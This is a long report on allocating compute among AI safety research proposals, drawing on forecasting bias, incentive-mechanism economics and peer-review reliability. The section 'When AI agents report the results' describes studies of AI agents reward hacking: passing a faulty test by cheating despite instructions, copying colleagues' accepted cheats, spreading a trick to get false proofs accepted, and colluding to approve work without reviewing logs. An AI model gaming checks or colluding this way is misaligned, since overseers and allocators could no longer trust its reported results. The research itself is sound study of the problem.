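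Some optimistic authors may also have judged their papers correctly but underestimated how inconsistent the reviewing is. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. That gave even a good author reason to put the chance of acceptance at 60% instead of 95%, but few did. For safety proposals, the finding affects how to treat estimates of the probability of success, the first term of the basic score. The team that wanted to study model internals put its chance at 20%, which is in the range where NeurIPS authors' estimates were reliable, while the monitoring team put its chance at 60%, which is in the range where they were unreliable. The monitoring team may still estimate better than those authors did if it can check how its earlier monitors turned out.

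### Railways, roads and the case for dishonesty

The best-known argument that forecasters lie comes from research on large construction projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten projects. Overruns averaged 28% overall, and about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

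Three years later they examined demand. Rail projects attracted about half the forecast number of passengers on average. A line with an average cost overrun and an average passenger shortfall would therefore carry about a third as many passengers per dollar as its promoters had promised. Road traffic forecasts were often badly wrong too, but in both directions, and actual traffic was slightly higher than forecast on average.

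Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reasoned that honest forecasters would err in both directions and improve with practice. The errors in rail and cost forecasts did not fit either pattern, and cost overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Forecasters also gained from getting projects approved. Flyvbjerg's team concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying. There is also some direct testimony from the 1980s, when the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who described pressure to revise their figures until the numbers supported a project.

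Critics have disputed each step. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that the optimizer's curse alone can make errors one-sided, since governments tend to build the projects with the most attractive forecasts. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected that the size of an overrun depends on which budget it is measured against. A budget set before engineers have settled the design will grow as people add stations or change the route, and that growth is not an error in forecasting the original project. Flyvbjerg has replied that the early budget is the right baseline because politicians relied on it when they decided to build.

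The studies of programmers and authors seem to weaken the claim that honest forecasters would learn. The programmers still believed in a speed-up after finishing the work. The authors overestimated their chances straight after reading the true acceptance rate, and in more than 30% of the answers about rejected papers, the author reported that the reviews had improved their opinion of the work. Optimism can evidently survive much contrary evidence, so one-sided errors that persist for decades show that something is wrong with the forecasts, but they can't establish that anyone lied.

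### Requests for money in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling a subject the true cost of a project and recording what the subject asks for. John Evans, Lynn Hannan, Ranjani Krishnan and Donald Moser (2001) did this in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*. Their subjects played managers who privately knew their production costs, requested a budget from headquarters and kept whatever they didn't spend. Standard economic theory predicts that every manager will ask for the maximum.

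Subjects often gave up money to make honest or partly honest funding requests, and they generally did not lie more when lying paid more. Suppose a project's true cost is 50 and headquarters will approve anything up to 60 (invented figures). A purely selfish manager asks for 60, a fully honest one asks for 50, and one who asks for 54 has lied but has also given up 6. Subjects were less honest under a contract that gave them a smaller share of the total profit, which suggests that people pad their requests more when they think the terms are unfair.

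Simpler experiments give a clearer idea of how many people lie and by how much. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had subjects roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. From the pattern of reports, they estimated that 39% of subjects were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) pooled 90 such studies and found that subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

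Those figures are encouraging, but the stakes were a few dollars, and nobody's career or favourite idea was at risk. Frederick Rankin, Steven Schwartz and Richard Young (2008) found that people padded budgets less if they had to state the cost as a fact, when their request was final. Safety teams nearly always need a superior's approval, and when the subjects needed it too, the factual wording made much less difference, perhaps because they then saw the exchange as bargaining.

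A mixture of honest and dishonest people is in one way worse for an allocator than everyone being dishonest, because the liars benefit from the trust that the honest people have earned.

### When AI agents report the results

AI agents now carry out some safety research themselves, so part of the evidence behind a proposal may come from an agent's report. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic disclosed that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. An allocator who saw only the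 97% would have overestimated the benefit, even though the agents had broken no rule.

Agents also break rules to get a good score, which is called reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this behaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the fault.

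Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their colleagues' submissions, which labelled those that passed the tests as accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. When Vaid told lone agents, in a single sentence, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had not seen any other agent cheat.

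An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent greatly reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if it came afterwards. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% against 32%). That difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

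Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied colleagues' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company using Claude can't assume it is safe from the problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in real research.

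Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond faulty programming tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that a trick for getting false mathematical proofs accepted spread among 100 agents at Google DeepMind, although some agents raised the alarm and proposed fixes. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which paired agents earned a bonus for approving each other's correct work but were supposed to see a complete log first. The log was too long to send, and in 94% of the test sequences the agents approved work without it.

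Allocators can be misled when the errors of many agents stop being independent. Suppose ten agents test a new monitor and each has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. On average, fewer than one of the ten results will be false, and a false result will probably stand out. But if the agents share a record and the first accepted result is a cheat, most of the other nine may copy it, and their false results will agree with one another. The allocator could then mistake the copies for independent replications, and a human proposer could pass the figure on in good faith.

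Agents may also increase the number of proposals, and a longer list makes the optimizer's curse worse. Anthropic says that its employees, working with capable models, have produced far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

### Applying the findings to safety proposals

NeurIPS authors' median prediction was 2.7 times the acceptance rate, and Anthropic's staff may have overstated their gains by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Dividing every benefit estimate by a factor like these would not fix errors like the programmers', who had the sign of the effect wrong, and it would leave the ranking unchanged. To improve the ranking, an allocator needs to know which teams are more optimistic than others, and these studies give only hints about that, such as the low answers from METR's staff.

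The findings on costs carry over best, because a developer can make Flyvbjerg's comparison with its own records of the chip-hours and weeks each team requested and used. Overruns may have a large effect on a ranking. If a project that averts 24 units of harm overruns its budget by 45%, as the average rail project did, its score falls to about 16.6, below that of a project that averts 20 units and stays within the same budget.

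The benefits of a safety project are harder to estimate. The programmers had their own time records and the authors eventually got a decision, but both groups were still far too hopeful. Safety teams rarely get such feedback, so their errors are probably at least as large and last longer. Pessimism about AI adds to the optimism, because a team that overestimates a danger will also overestimate the benefit of reducing it. If a team believes sabotage would cause 200 units of expected harm and the true figure is 100, a monitor that stops half of it will seem to avert 100 units when it averts 50.

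The laboratory results on honesty also apply better to estimates of costs than to estimates of benefits. The subjects knew the true number, and many disliked stating a false one. A proposer estimating averted harm has no true number, only a range of defensible assumptions about future models, so choosing the most flattering one at each step doesn't feel like lying. Three assumptions that the proposer could defend to a colleague, each raising the estimate by 30%, make it 2.2 times as high.

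## Allocation rules that reward honest estimates

A team that expects its project to avert 24 units of harm may claim 40 to get more chips. Economists have worked out rules under which the team would do better to report 24. These rules are meant to deter deliberate exaggeration, not to correct sincere optimism. No AI developer is known to use them to choose safety projects, so the evidence comes from mathematics, Soviet planning and a machine-learning conference.

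### Bonuses for accurate forecasts

Soviet planners had the opposite problem. Factory managers understated what they could produce, because a low target was easier to meet. Under a reform that began in 1971, managers chose their own targets, and the bonus depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, described the scheme in three steps:

1. The planners set a base target and a base bonus.
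2. The manager makes a forecast. Each unit above the base target adds an amount β to the planned bonus, and each unit below it subtracts β.
3. After the work, each unit produced beyond the forecast adds α, and each unit short of it subtracts γ.

Suppose an AI company tests a new monitor by planting 100 attacks among its agents' actions. It sets a base target of 50 catches, a base bonus of $5,000, and rates of α = $100, β = $200 and γ = $300. The monitoring team knows that the monitor will catch 60.

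| Forecast | Planned bonus | Adjustment after catching 60 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $3,000 | +$2,000 | $5,000 |
| 60 | $7,000 | none | $7,000 |
| 80 | $11,000 | −$6,000 | $5,000 |

Honest forecasts earn a larger bonus because α is smaller than β and β is smaller than γ. Forecasting one attack too many adds $200 to the planned bonus but then loses $300, and forecasting one too few removes $200 but earns back only $100, so either error lowers the final bonus by $100.

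A team is rarely certain of its result. Weitzman showed that it will then choose the forecast for which

chance of meeting the forecast = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

With the rates above, the chance is 50%, so the team reports the middle of its range. If the company raises γ to $600, the chance becomes 80%, and the team reports a figure it is fairly sure of reaching. A team that dislikes risk will report a still lower figure. Weitzman advised basing β on the value of a unit promised in advance, α on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ on the loss from an unexpected shortfall. For a monitor, γ should be high, because a company that believes the forecast may run more agents.

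The scheme has a serious flaw if the forecast also decides who gets the chips. A Soviet factory kept operating whatever target its manager chose, but a safety team with a low forecast may get no project and no bonus. Suppose the monitoring team would lose the chips with an honest forecast of 60 but win them with 80. It would then get nothing by being honest, but $5,000 and the chips by exaggerating. With γ at $600, exaggerating would cost the team $1,000, which people who have spent a year on an idea might gladly pay to get the chips.

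Cost forecasts suit the scheme better. Weitzman suggested using it when a government hires a firm to build a pilot reactor and wants an honest early estimate of the cost. An AI company has exact records of chip-hours, so it could choose a project first and then pay the team for accurately forecasting how many chip-hours the project will use. That wouldn't improve the choice of project, but it would discourage teams from holding spare chips in reserve.

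Teams can also game the scheme over several rounds. If this quarter's result becomes next quarter's base target, a team that could catch 90 attacks may stop at 70. Soviet planners meant to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time, which weakened the motive to hold back. Quarterly budgets, like those reported at OpenAI, would strengthen it.

For probabilities, a *proper scoring rule* does a similar job. It is a penalty that is lowest, on average, for people who report the probability they believe. The squared gap between forecast and outcome, described earlier for the NeurIPS authors, is one example. If a team believes the probability is p and reports q, it should expect a penalty of

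(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The team can't change the second term, so it does best by setting q equal to p. If the model-internals team believes its chance of success is 20% and reports 20%, it expects a penalty of 0.16. If it reports 50% instead, it expects a penalty of 0.25.

The penalty has to outweigh the value of getting the chips, and the company sees an outcome only for the projects it funds. Colleagues who want nothing from the project don't have this conflict of interest, which is a reason to ask them instead, perhaps through a prediction market. The forecast must also concern a definite event, such as whether the new method finds a hidden goal in a test model by June, because nobody can score a vague forecast that the company will be safer.

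### Paying every team on the total

Another approach is to make each team care about everybody's results. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a conglomerate's units to report accurately to its head. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, considered a company whose headquarters allocates funds among divisions that affect one another. Under a Groves scheme, every team reports its estimate, the company picks the plan with the highest reported total, and each team's pay is proportional to

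its own measured result + the results that other teams reported for the chosen plan − an amount that its own report can't affect

In the earlier example, the three proposals have true benefits of 28 for A, 24 for B and 22 for C (rounded down from 22.5), and the company can fund one. This calculation leaves out the subtracted amount for now. If B's proposer reports 24, the company funds A and bases the proposer's pay on A's 28. If B's proposer claims 40, the company funds B, measures a result of 24 and bases the pay on that, so the proposer loses 4 units of pay by lying.

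Paying each team a share of the actual total looks simpler than the Groves scheme but protects honest reporting less. Suppose team A's proposal is worth only 20, but the team claims 35. If team B honestly reports that its proposal is worth 24, the company funds A's and everyone shares in 20. Team B would do better to claim 36, win the funding, and share in 24. Under the Groves scheme, team B's pay would depend on the 35 that team A claimed, so team B could report honestly without losing money. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, honesty is the best choice for a manager who doesn't mind effort under the Groves scheme whatever the other managers do, but under profit sharing only if the others are honest too.

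These payments are expensive, however. When every team reports honestly, the company pays A, B and C on the basis of 28 each, or 84 in all, for a project that averts 28. It can reduce the bill by subtracting from each team's pay the best total the company could have had without that team. That total is 24 for A and 28 for B and C, so A receives 4 and the others receive nothing. The incentives stay the same because no team's report affects the amount subtracted from its own pay. But if B instead claims 40 and wins, its pay is 24 − 28, or −4, and the company would have to take money from its own researchers.

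Teams can also collude. Without the subtraction, A could report 100 instead of 28 without lowering its own pay, and B and C would each be paid based on the 100. With the subtraction, B and C could agree to report only 10, which would raise A's pay from 4 to 18, and A could do the same for them in the next round. People who work in the same building and review each other's code could arrange this without much difficulty.

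A Groves scheme would remove one source of inflated estimates among safety projects, since a team gains nothing by claiming credit for preventing harm that another team's monitor already prevents. But the company has to measure the result of whichever project it funds, because if it paid B based on B's own report, B would claim 40 and be paid for 40 whatever the project achieved.

The teams may not be motivated mainly by money, either. In *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982) observed that if managers didn't care which division got a resource, headquarters could just ask them where it would do the most good. They thought much of the earlier literature was flawed because its models gave managers no reason to lie. Safety researchers usually care whose idea the company tries. If team B values doing the project more than the 4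 units of pay it would lose by exaggerating, it will still exaggerate.

### A default winner and a check on challengers

Bonus formulas of this kind would be unusual for research staff, and an allocator may prefer to check claims. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for an allocator who has one thing to give, can't use payments, and can check any claim at a cost. The allocator chooses a favoured proposer and a threshold in advance, and then:

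1. Every team reports its benefit estimate, and the allocator subtracts the cost of checking it.
2. If every team except the favourite is below the threshold, the favourite wins without a check.
3. If any other team is above the threshold, the allocator checks the team with the highest figure, which may be the favourite. That team wins if the check confirms its report. If not, another team gets the slot.

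Suppose A is the favourite, a check costs 3 and the threshold is 25. If B and C honestly report 24 and 22, their figures are 21 and 19 after subtracting the cost of a check. Both are below the threshold, so A gets the slot without a check. If B instead claims 40, its figure is 37, which is above the threshold. The company checks B's claim, finds that the true value is 24, and gives the slot to someone else. B gains nothing by exaggerating, but the company has spent 3 on the check.

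A has no reason to lie either. If B and C are both below the threshold, A wins regardless of what it reports. If either is above the threshold, A can win only by passing a check.

Checking the highest claim every time would also reward honesty, but the company would net 25 from A instead of 28. Having a default winner saves the cost of a check unless another team makes an exceptional claim.

The right threshold depends on what the company believes about the favourite, A, before anyone reports. Suppose it thinks A's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 to 40, an average of 28, and the best rival is worth 25 after the cost of a check. The company can give A the slot unchecked and expect 28, or it can compare the two reports and check the higher one. If it compares them, half the time A is worth less than 28 and the company nets 25 from the rival. Otherwise A is worth 34 on average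 and the company nets 31. The average is again 28, so the threshold is 25, and comparing the reports is better only when the rival is worth more than that after a check.

The company calculates this threshold for each team and makes the team with the highest one the favourite. A project with the same average of 28 but a range from 8 to 48 would have a threshold of about 20.5, lower than A's, so A is the better default. Checks are more useful when the company is less sure what it will find, so it should check the untried idea.

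The company will sometimes fund the wrong project. If A were worth only 16, the company would still choose it over B's honest estimate of 24, without checking. The thresholds also depend on the company's beliefs about how good such projects tend to be, and those beliefs are unreliable for safety work. Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study the same kind of problem for an allocator who is unsure how project values are distributed.

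This rule suits safety work better than bonuses do because a check doesn't have to measure averted harm. In the model, the checker learns the facts that the team knows, and the allocator uses them to judge the project's expected benefit. For team B, those facts might be pilot results, code and failed experiments. A check can reveal that a team is hiding a failed pilot. It may also correct a sincere but optimistic estimate if the checker draws a different conclusion from the same facts, although every optimistic claim above the threshold costs the company another 3.

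Ben-Porath and colleagues show that small errors in checking make the rule only slightly worse. If checks reveal nothing, the company should ignore the reports and fund the project it expects to be best. The researchers don't solve the cases in between, which probably include most checks of safety research.

The company can check less often if a team caught lying loses more than the present slot. Suppose the company also bars the team from a later round that the team values as much as the present slot. Checking half of the winning claims is then enough, because a liar is as likely to lose a slot as to gain one.

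The rule gives teams a reason to make themselves hard to check, because a high checking cost can make a team the favourite. If the cost of checking A doubled from 3 to 6, A's threshold would rise from 25 to about 27. Team A could raise its checking cost by keeping poor records or using tests that only its own members can run. Other teams may also suspect that the favourite is just the executive's friend. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that an organisation may need to treat everyone alike to show that it isn't biased, even if doing so has drawbacks. An official favourite would be hard to announce at OpenAI, where several people linked the Superalignment team's shortage of compute to Sutskever's loss of influence.

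*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) designs rules for people who report their own performance when checks are scarce, and uses proper scoring rules when the checks are noisy. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) also deals with scarce checks, and applies Stackelberg security games to AI safety. In these games, a defender commits to a pattern of inspections, and an attacker observes it before choosing where to strike. Airport police in Los Angeles have used such models to schedule patrols.

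Kim and colleagues would use them to decide which training data to audit, how to divide reviewers among areas such as medicine and coding, and which model to trust with which task. They offer a research agenda without experiments and don't address the choice between safety projects, but their argument for random inspections applies to that choice too. If a company always audits compute figures and never audits pilot results, teams will exaggerate their pilot results.

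### Checking afterwards, and why it can end in a draw

Some claims cannot be checked until the work is done, and by then the team has used the chips. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2016) studies an allocator who learns a project's true value after funding it and can then take away only part of what the winner gained.

Giving the slot to the team with the highest claim fails completely here. A team with a weak project has almost no chance if it is honest, so it claims the maximum and risks a penalty. Teams with middling projects then have to do the same, and so do the rest. Since every claim is the same, the company is in effect choosing at random.

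To keep weak teams honest, the company has to give them some chance of winning. If a weak team that lies and wins keeps a quarter of the prize, an honest weak team must have at least a quarter of a strong team's chance of winning. This limits how strongly the company can favour the best project.

With few teams, the best rule is a contest with a floor and a cap. Suppose the floor is 20 and the cap is 30. Projects worth 5 and 15 both count as 20. A project worth 28 beats one worth 24, but projects worth 35 and 50 both count as 30, and the company draws lots between them. The company punishes a winner that reported a value above both the floor and the project's true value.

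With more teams, the floor and the cap merge into one threshold. Suppose ten teams apply, their projects are equally likely to avert anything from 0 to 60 units, and the company can take back three quarters of the prize. The model then gives this procedure:

1. Each team states whether its project is worth at least 40.
2. Every team that answers yes goes on the shortlist. Each of the others joins it with a probability of about one in four.
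3. The company draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all ten teams if the shortlist is empty.
4. If the winner answered yes and its project proves to be worth less than 40, the company imposes the penalty.

A strong team wins about 20% of the time and a weak one about 5%. A weak team that lies also wins 20% of the time but keeps only a quarter of the prize, so its expected prize is the same as if it had reported honestly. The winning project averts 40 units on average, compared with 30 under a pure lottery and about 55 if the allocator could see the true values.

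In this example, the average is 40 whenever there are three or more teams. Extra applicants don't produce a better winner, as they normally would, because the company can't tell the extra good projects from the extra bad ones. If AI agents let staff produce many more proposals, a company that relied on later checks might gain nothing from the extra proposals.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. If the company could take back only 19% of the prize, the average would fall to 31.6, barely better than a lottery. A small chance of discovery has the same effect as a small penalty, so a 19% chance that a liar loses everything also gives 31.6. The expected penalty for safety projects is probably similarly small, because nobody observes the averted harm, used chip-hours can't be recovered, and the team's leader may have moved to a competitor before the check. If so, an elaborate contest between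 benefit estimates would do little better than a lottery, which wouldn't require teams to prepare presentations.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also assume that each team knows its project's true value. A real team may answer yes in good faith and be wrong. If the company punishes the team for the mistake, researchers will learn to propose projects whose results they can predict.

### Refusing some good projects

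Teams can also exaggerate what they need. In 1985 Rick Antle and Gary Eppen analysed a manager who knows the true cost of a project, asks for more and keeps the difference. They showed why a company might then refuse projects that are worth their cost.

Suppose a safety test is worth as much to the company as 60 chips used elsewhere. The team knows whether it needs 20, 30 or 50 chips, and the company considers each equally likely. If the company will grant up to 50, the team always asks for 50 and uses the spare chips for its own purposes. The company can instead announce a lower amount and grant exactly that to any team that accepts it.

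| Limit | Chance that the project goes ahead | Gain when it does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chips | 3 in 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 chips | 2 in 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 chips | 1 in 3 | 40 | 13.3 |

The best limit is 30. A team that needs 20 gains nothing by claiming to need 30, because it gets 30 either way, and a team that needs 50 has to turn the offer down. The company loses a project that would have gained it 10, but it stops giving 50 to projects that need far less. The limit works as a *hurdle rate*, a minimum return on investment. The company funds a project only if it gets back at least twice what it puts in, even though any return above the cost would be worth having.

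A hurdle works against padded costs because a team that understates its costs to clear it gets too few chips to deliver. Teams can still inflate their benefits, though. If the company requires an estimate of at least 25 units of averted harm, a team whose project would avert 15 can write down 26.

The company must also be able to tell whether the team did the work, and executives must keep to the limit. A team that needs 50 chips can accept 30, use them, and come back for 20 more. By then, refusing would waste the first 30, while granting 20 more would produce a result worth 60, so a sensible executive agrees. Once teams expect this, the limit no longer constrains them. A company that hears requests between budget rounds, as OpenAI did with its "flex" compute, would find the limit particularly hard to keep.

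### Asking a team only to rank its own ideas

The NeurIPS authors were poor at predicting whether their papers would be accepted but somewhat better at telling which of their papers was stronger. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, designed a rule called the *isotonic mechanism*, which requires each author only to rank their own papers. Reviewers score the papers, and the mechanism adjusts those scores to fit the author's ranking while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

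Suppose reviewers give a safety team's three proposals 6, 8 and 4, but the team ranks the first above the second. The first two scores conflict with the ranking, so the mechanism replaces both with their average, giving 7, 7 and 4. If the team's order had matched the reviewers', the scores would have stayed the same. The total is 18 before and after, so a team can't use its ranking to raise all its scores at once.

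Whether a team should rank its proposals honestly depends on what it wants. Suppose three proposals are worth 8, 6 and 4, and the reviewers score them correctly. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a reversed ranking turns them into 6, 6 and 6. If the company funds everything above 7, the team gets one grant by ranking honestly and none by reversing the order. But if the company funds everything above 5.5, reversing the order gets the team three grants instead of two. Su's proof that honest ranking is in the author's interest excludes the second case by assuming that each extra point on a proposal is worth at least as much to the author as the point before, which isn't true of a team that only wants as many grants as possible. The proof also assumes that authors know the true order of their papers.

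Su, Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, 2024). They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they took one review at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the adjusted and unadjusted scores with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they handled papers with several authors.

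The rankings were informative but far from reliable. The conference accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest, but in 42% of cases an author's lowest-ranked paper got an initial score at least as good as that of the highest-ranked one. The error reduction is also relative to a single review, so a company that already averages four reviews of each proposal has less noise to remove and should expect a smaller gain.

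Reviewers can agree with each other and still misjudge quality. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) followed ICML 2023 submissions and found that authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted later citations better than review scores did. The conference had rejected seven of the 22 submissions that later received more than 150 citations. Authors may have increased citations to their favorite papers by promoting them, but they do seem to know something that reviewers miss.

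The rankings had no effect on which papers the conference accepted, and the organisers told authors so beforehand. Only 59% of the authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Su and colleagues list several reasons to cheat. A professor might rank a student's paper higher because the student is about to look for a job, and an author might push a weak paper now and save a strong one for the next conference. A safety team could likewise rank its least fundable idea first this quarter and save a stronger one for later. Su and colleagues therefore recommend modest uses, such as deciding which papers need another reviewer. The mechanism did well at this. In 79% of cases, the papers whose scores it changed most were the ones whose reviews had most surprised the authors, compared with 50% for the papers on which reviewers disagreed most.

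For an AI company, the larger limitation is that a team's ranking doesn't compare its proposals with other teams' work. If A, B and C come from three different teams with one proposal each, the mechanism leaves every score unchanged. It is most useful for a large safety team with ten ideas, whose members know far better than any executive which two to try first.

### Which rule fits which claim

| Rule | What the company must observe | Whom it must trust | How teams can game it |
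|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast bonuses and scoring rules | A measurable result | Whoever sets the targets and runs the test | Hold back results to keep the next target low |
| Groves scheme | The funded project's result, in the same units as the estimates | Whoever measures it, and the teams not to collude | Agree on reports with other teams |
| Favoured proposer | The facts behind the highest claim, before funding | The checker, and whoever picks the favourite | Become expensive to check |
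| Later check with a limited penalty | The project's true value, at least some of the time | The checker, and whoever runs the draw | Leave before the check |
| Spending limit | Whether the team did the work | Executives, to refuse good projects | Accept the limit, then ask for more |
| Ranking one's own proposals | Independent review scores | The reviewers, and the team's knowledge of its own work | Rank by career needs, or to get more projects over the line |

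Because nobody can measure averted harm, a company could use forecast bonuses, Groves schemes and later penalties only with a substitute measure, such as the number of planted attacks a monitor catches. Teams would then work to improve that measure. For example, a monitoring team paid for each planted attack caught would have an incentive to train its monitor on similar attacks. Favoured-proposer checks and teams' own rankings avoid this problem because they rely on what a team knows when it applies. They are therefore more promising for benefit estimates, while forecast bonuses and spending limits are better suited to estimates of chip-hours.

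A company could combine these rules. Each safety team would rank its own ideas and put forward the best one or two. The company would name a default winner, check any rival whose claim was high enough, and then ask the winning team for a chip-hour forecast with a bonus attached. Whether this would work depends largely on what executives do when they dislike the result. If team B fails its check and its leader threatens to resign, the company may be tempted to give the team chips anyway, which would give other teams less reason to be honest in their next estimates.

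## Whether reviewers, markets and AI models rank proposals better

A company can get its estimates from people who aren't asking for the chips, instead of paying proposers to be honest. Science funders have long sent grant applications to outside experts. A few companies have let their staff bet on projects, and researchers have recently trained AI models to predict which of two ideas will work. None of this evidence comes from safety teams at an AI developer, so we can only infer that it applies to them. An outside judge has less reason to exaggerate than the proposer but usually knows less about the project, so the ranking could get better or worse.

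### How far reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better. Hamilton (2018) explains part of the reason in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses, but the same weaknesses could earn a good score from one reviewer and a bad score from another.

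Discussion makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. An AI company with a single committee would see its members agree but would not find out whether another committee would have chosen differently.

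However, Pier and colleagues used only good applications, all of which the NIH had funded, some at the first attempt and the rest after revision. When proposals are nearly equal, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and agreement falls even among reviewers who could easily tell a good proposal from a terrible one. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to a biomedical programme. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from who reviewed them. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 across all 72, but estimates for the top applications alone were low and sometimes zero.

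Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, had far more data, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They put the reliability of one reviewer at between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviewers helps, according to a standard formula in which r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers:

reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

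If r is 0.25, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.5, and the average from nine has a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. The Norwegian funders would have needed about 8 to 14 reviewers for each application. An AI company may have only five people who can judge a new way of reading a model's internals, and two of them may be on the team that proposed it.

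Choosing reviewers more carefully would not solve the problem. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues were surprised to find that reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

The allocator can use reliability to set the weight for shrinkage, since both measure how much of the variation in estimates reflects real differences between projects. Suppose three reviewers with a combined reliability of 0.5 estimate a project's benefit at 30, when the average project's benefit is 20. The corrected estimate is 25, halfway between the two. Shrinkage doesn't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share.

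Conference committees agree more often than chance would predict, but not by much. The NeurIPS committees mentioned earlier disagreed on 23% of the papers they both reviewed in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees would have disagreed on 35% if they had chosen at random. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, as in a similar test in 2014.

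The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. From the same 882 submissions, one committee picked 29 for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one. A company with room for one or two safety proposals out of thirty has to be similarly selective.

### Whether better scores mean better research

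Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of 137,215 NIH grants with the research that followed (the paper is annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers therefore seem to notice something that an applicant's CV doesn't reveal. But the study covered only funded projects, so it can't show how many good ones the NIH rejected.

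Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. If you pick one from the more cited half of these grants and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time. Grants with scores in the top 2% got more citations than the rest, but between 3% and 20%, where the NIH has to set its funding cutoff, the scores hardly predicted later citations.

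The result for the top 2% may not show that reviewers judged well either. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, suggests that researchers may get both good scores and citations because they are famous. Li and Agha controlled for publication record, career stage and institution, which should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

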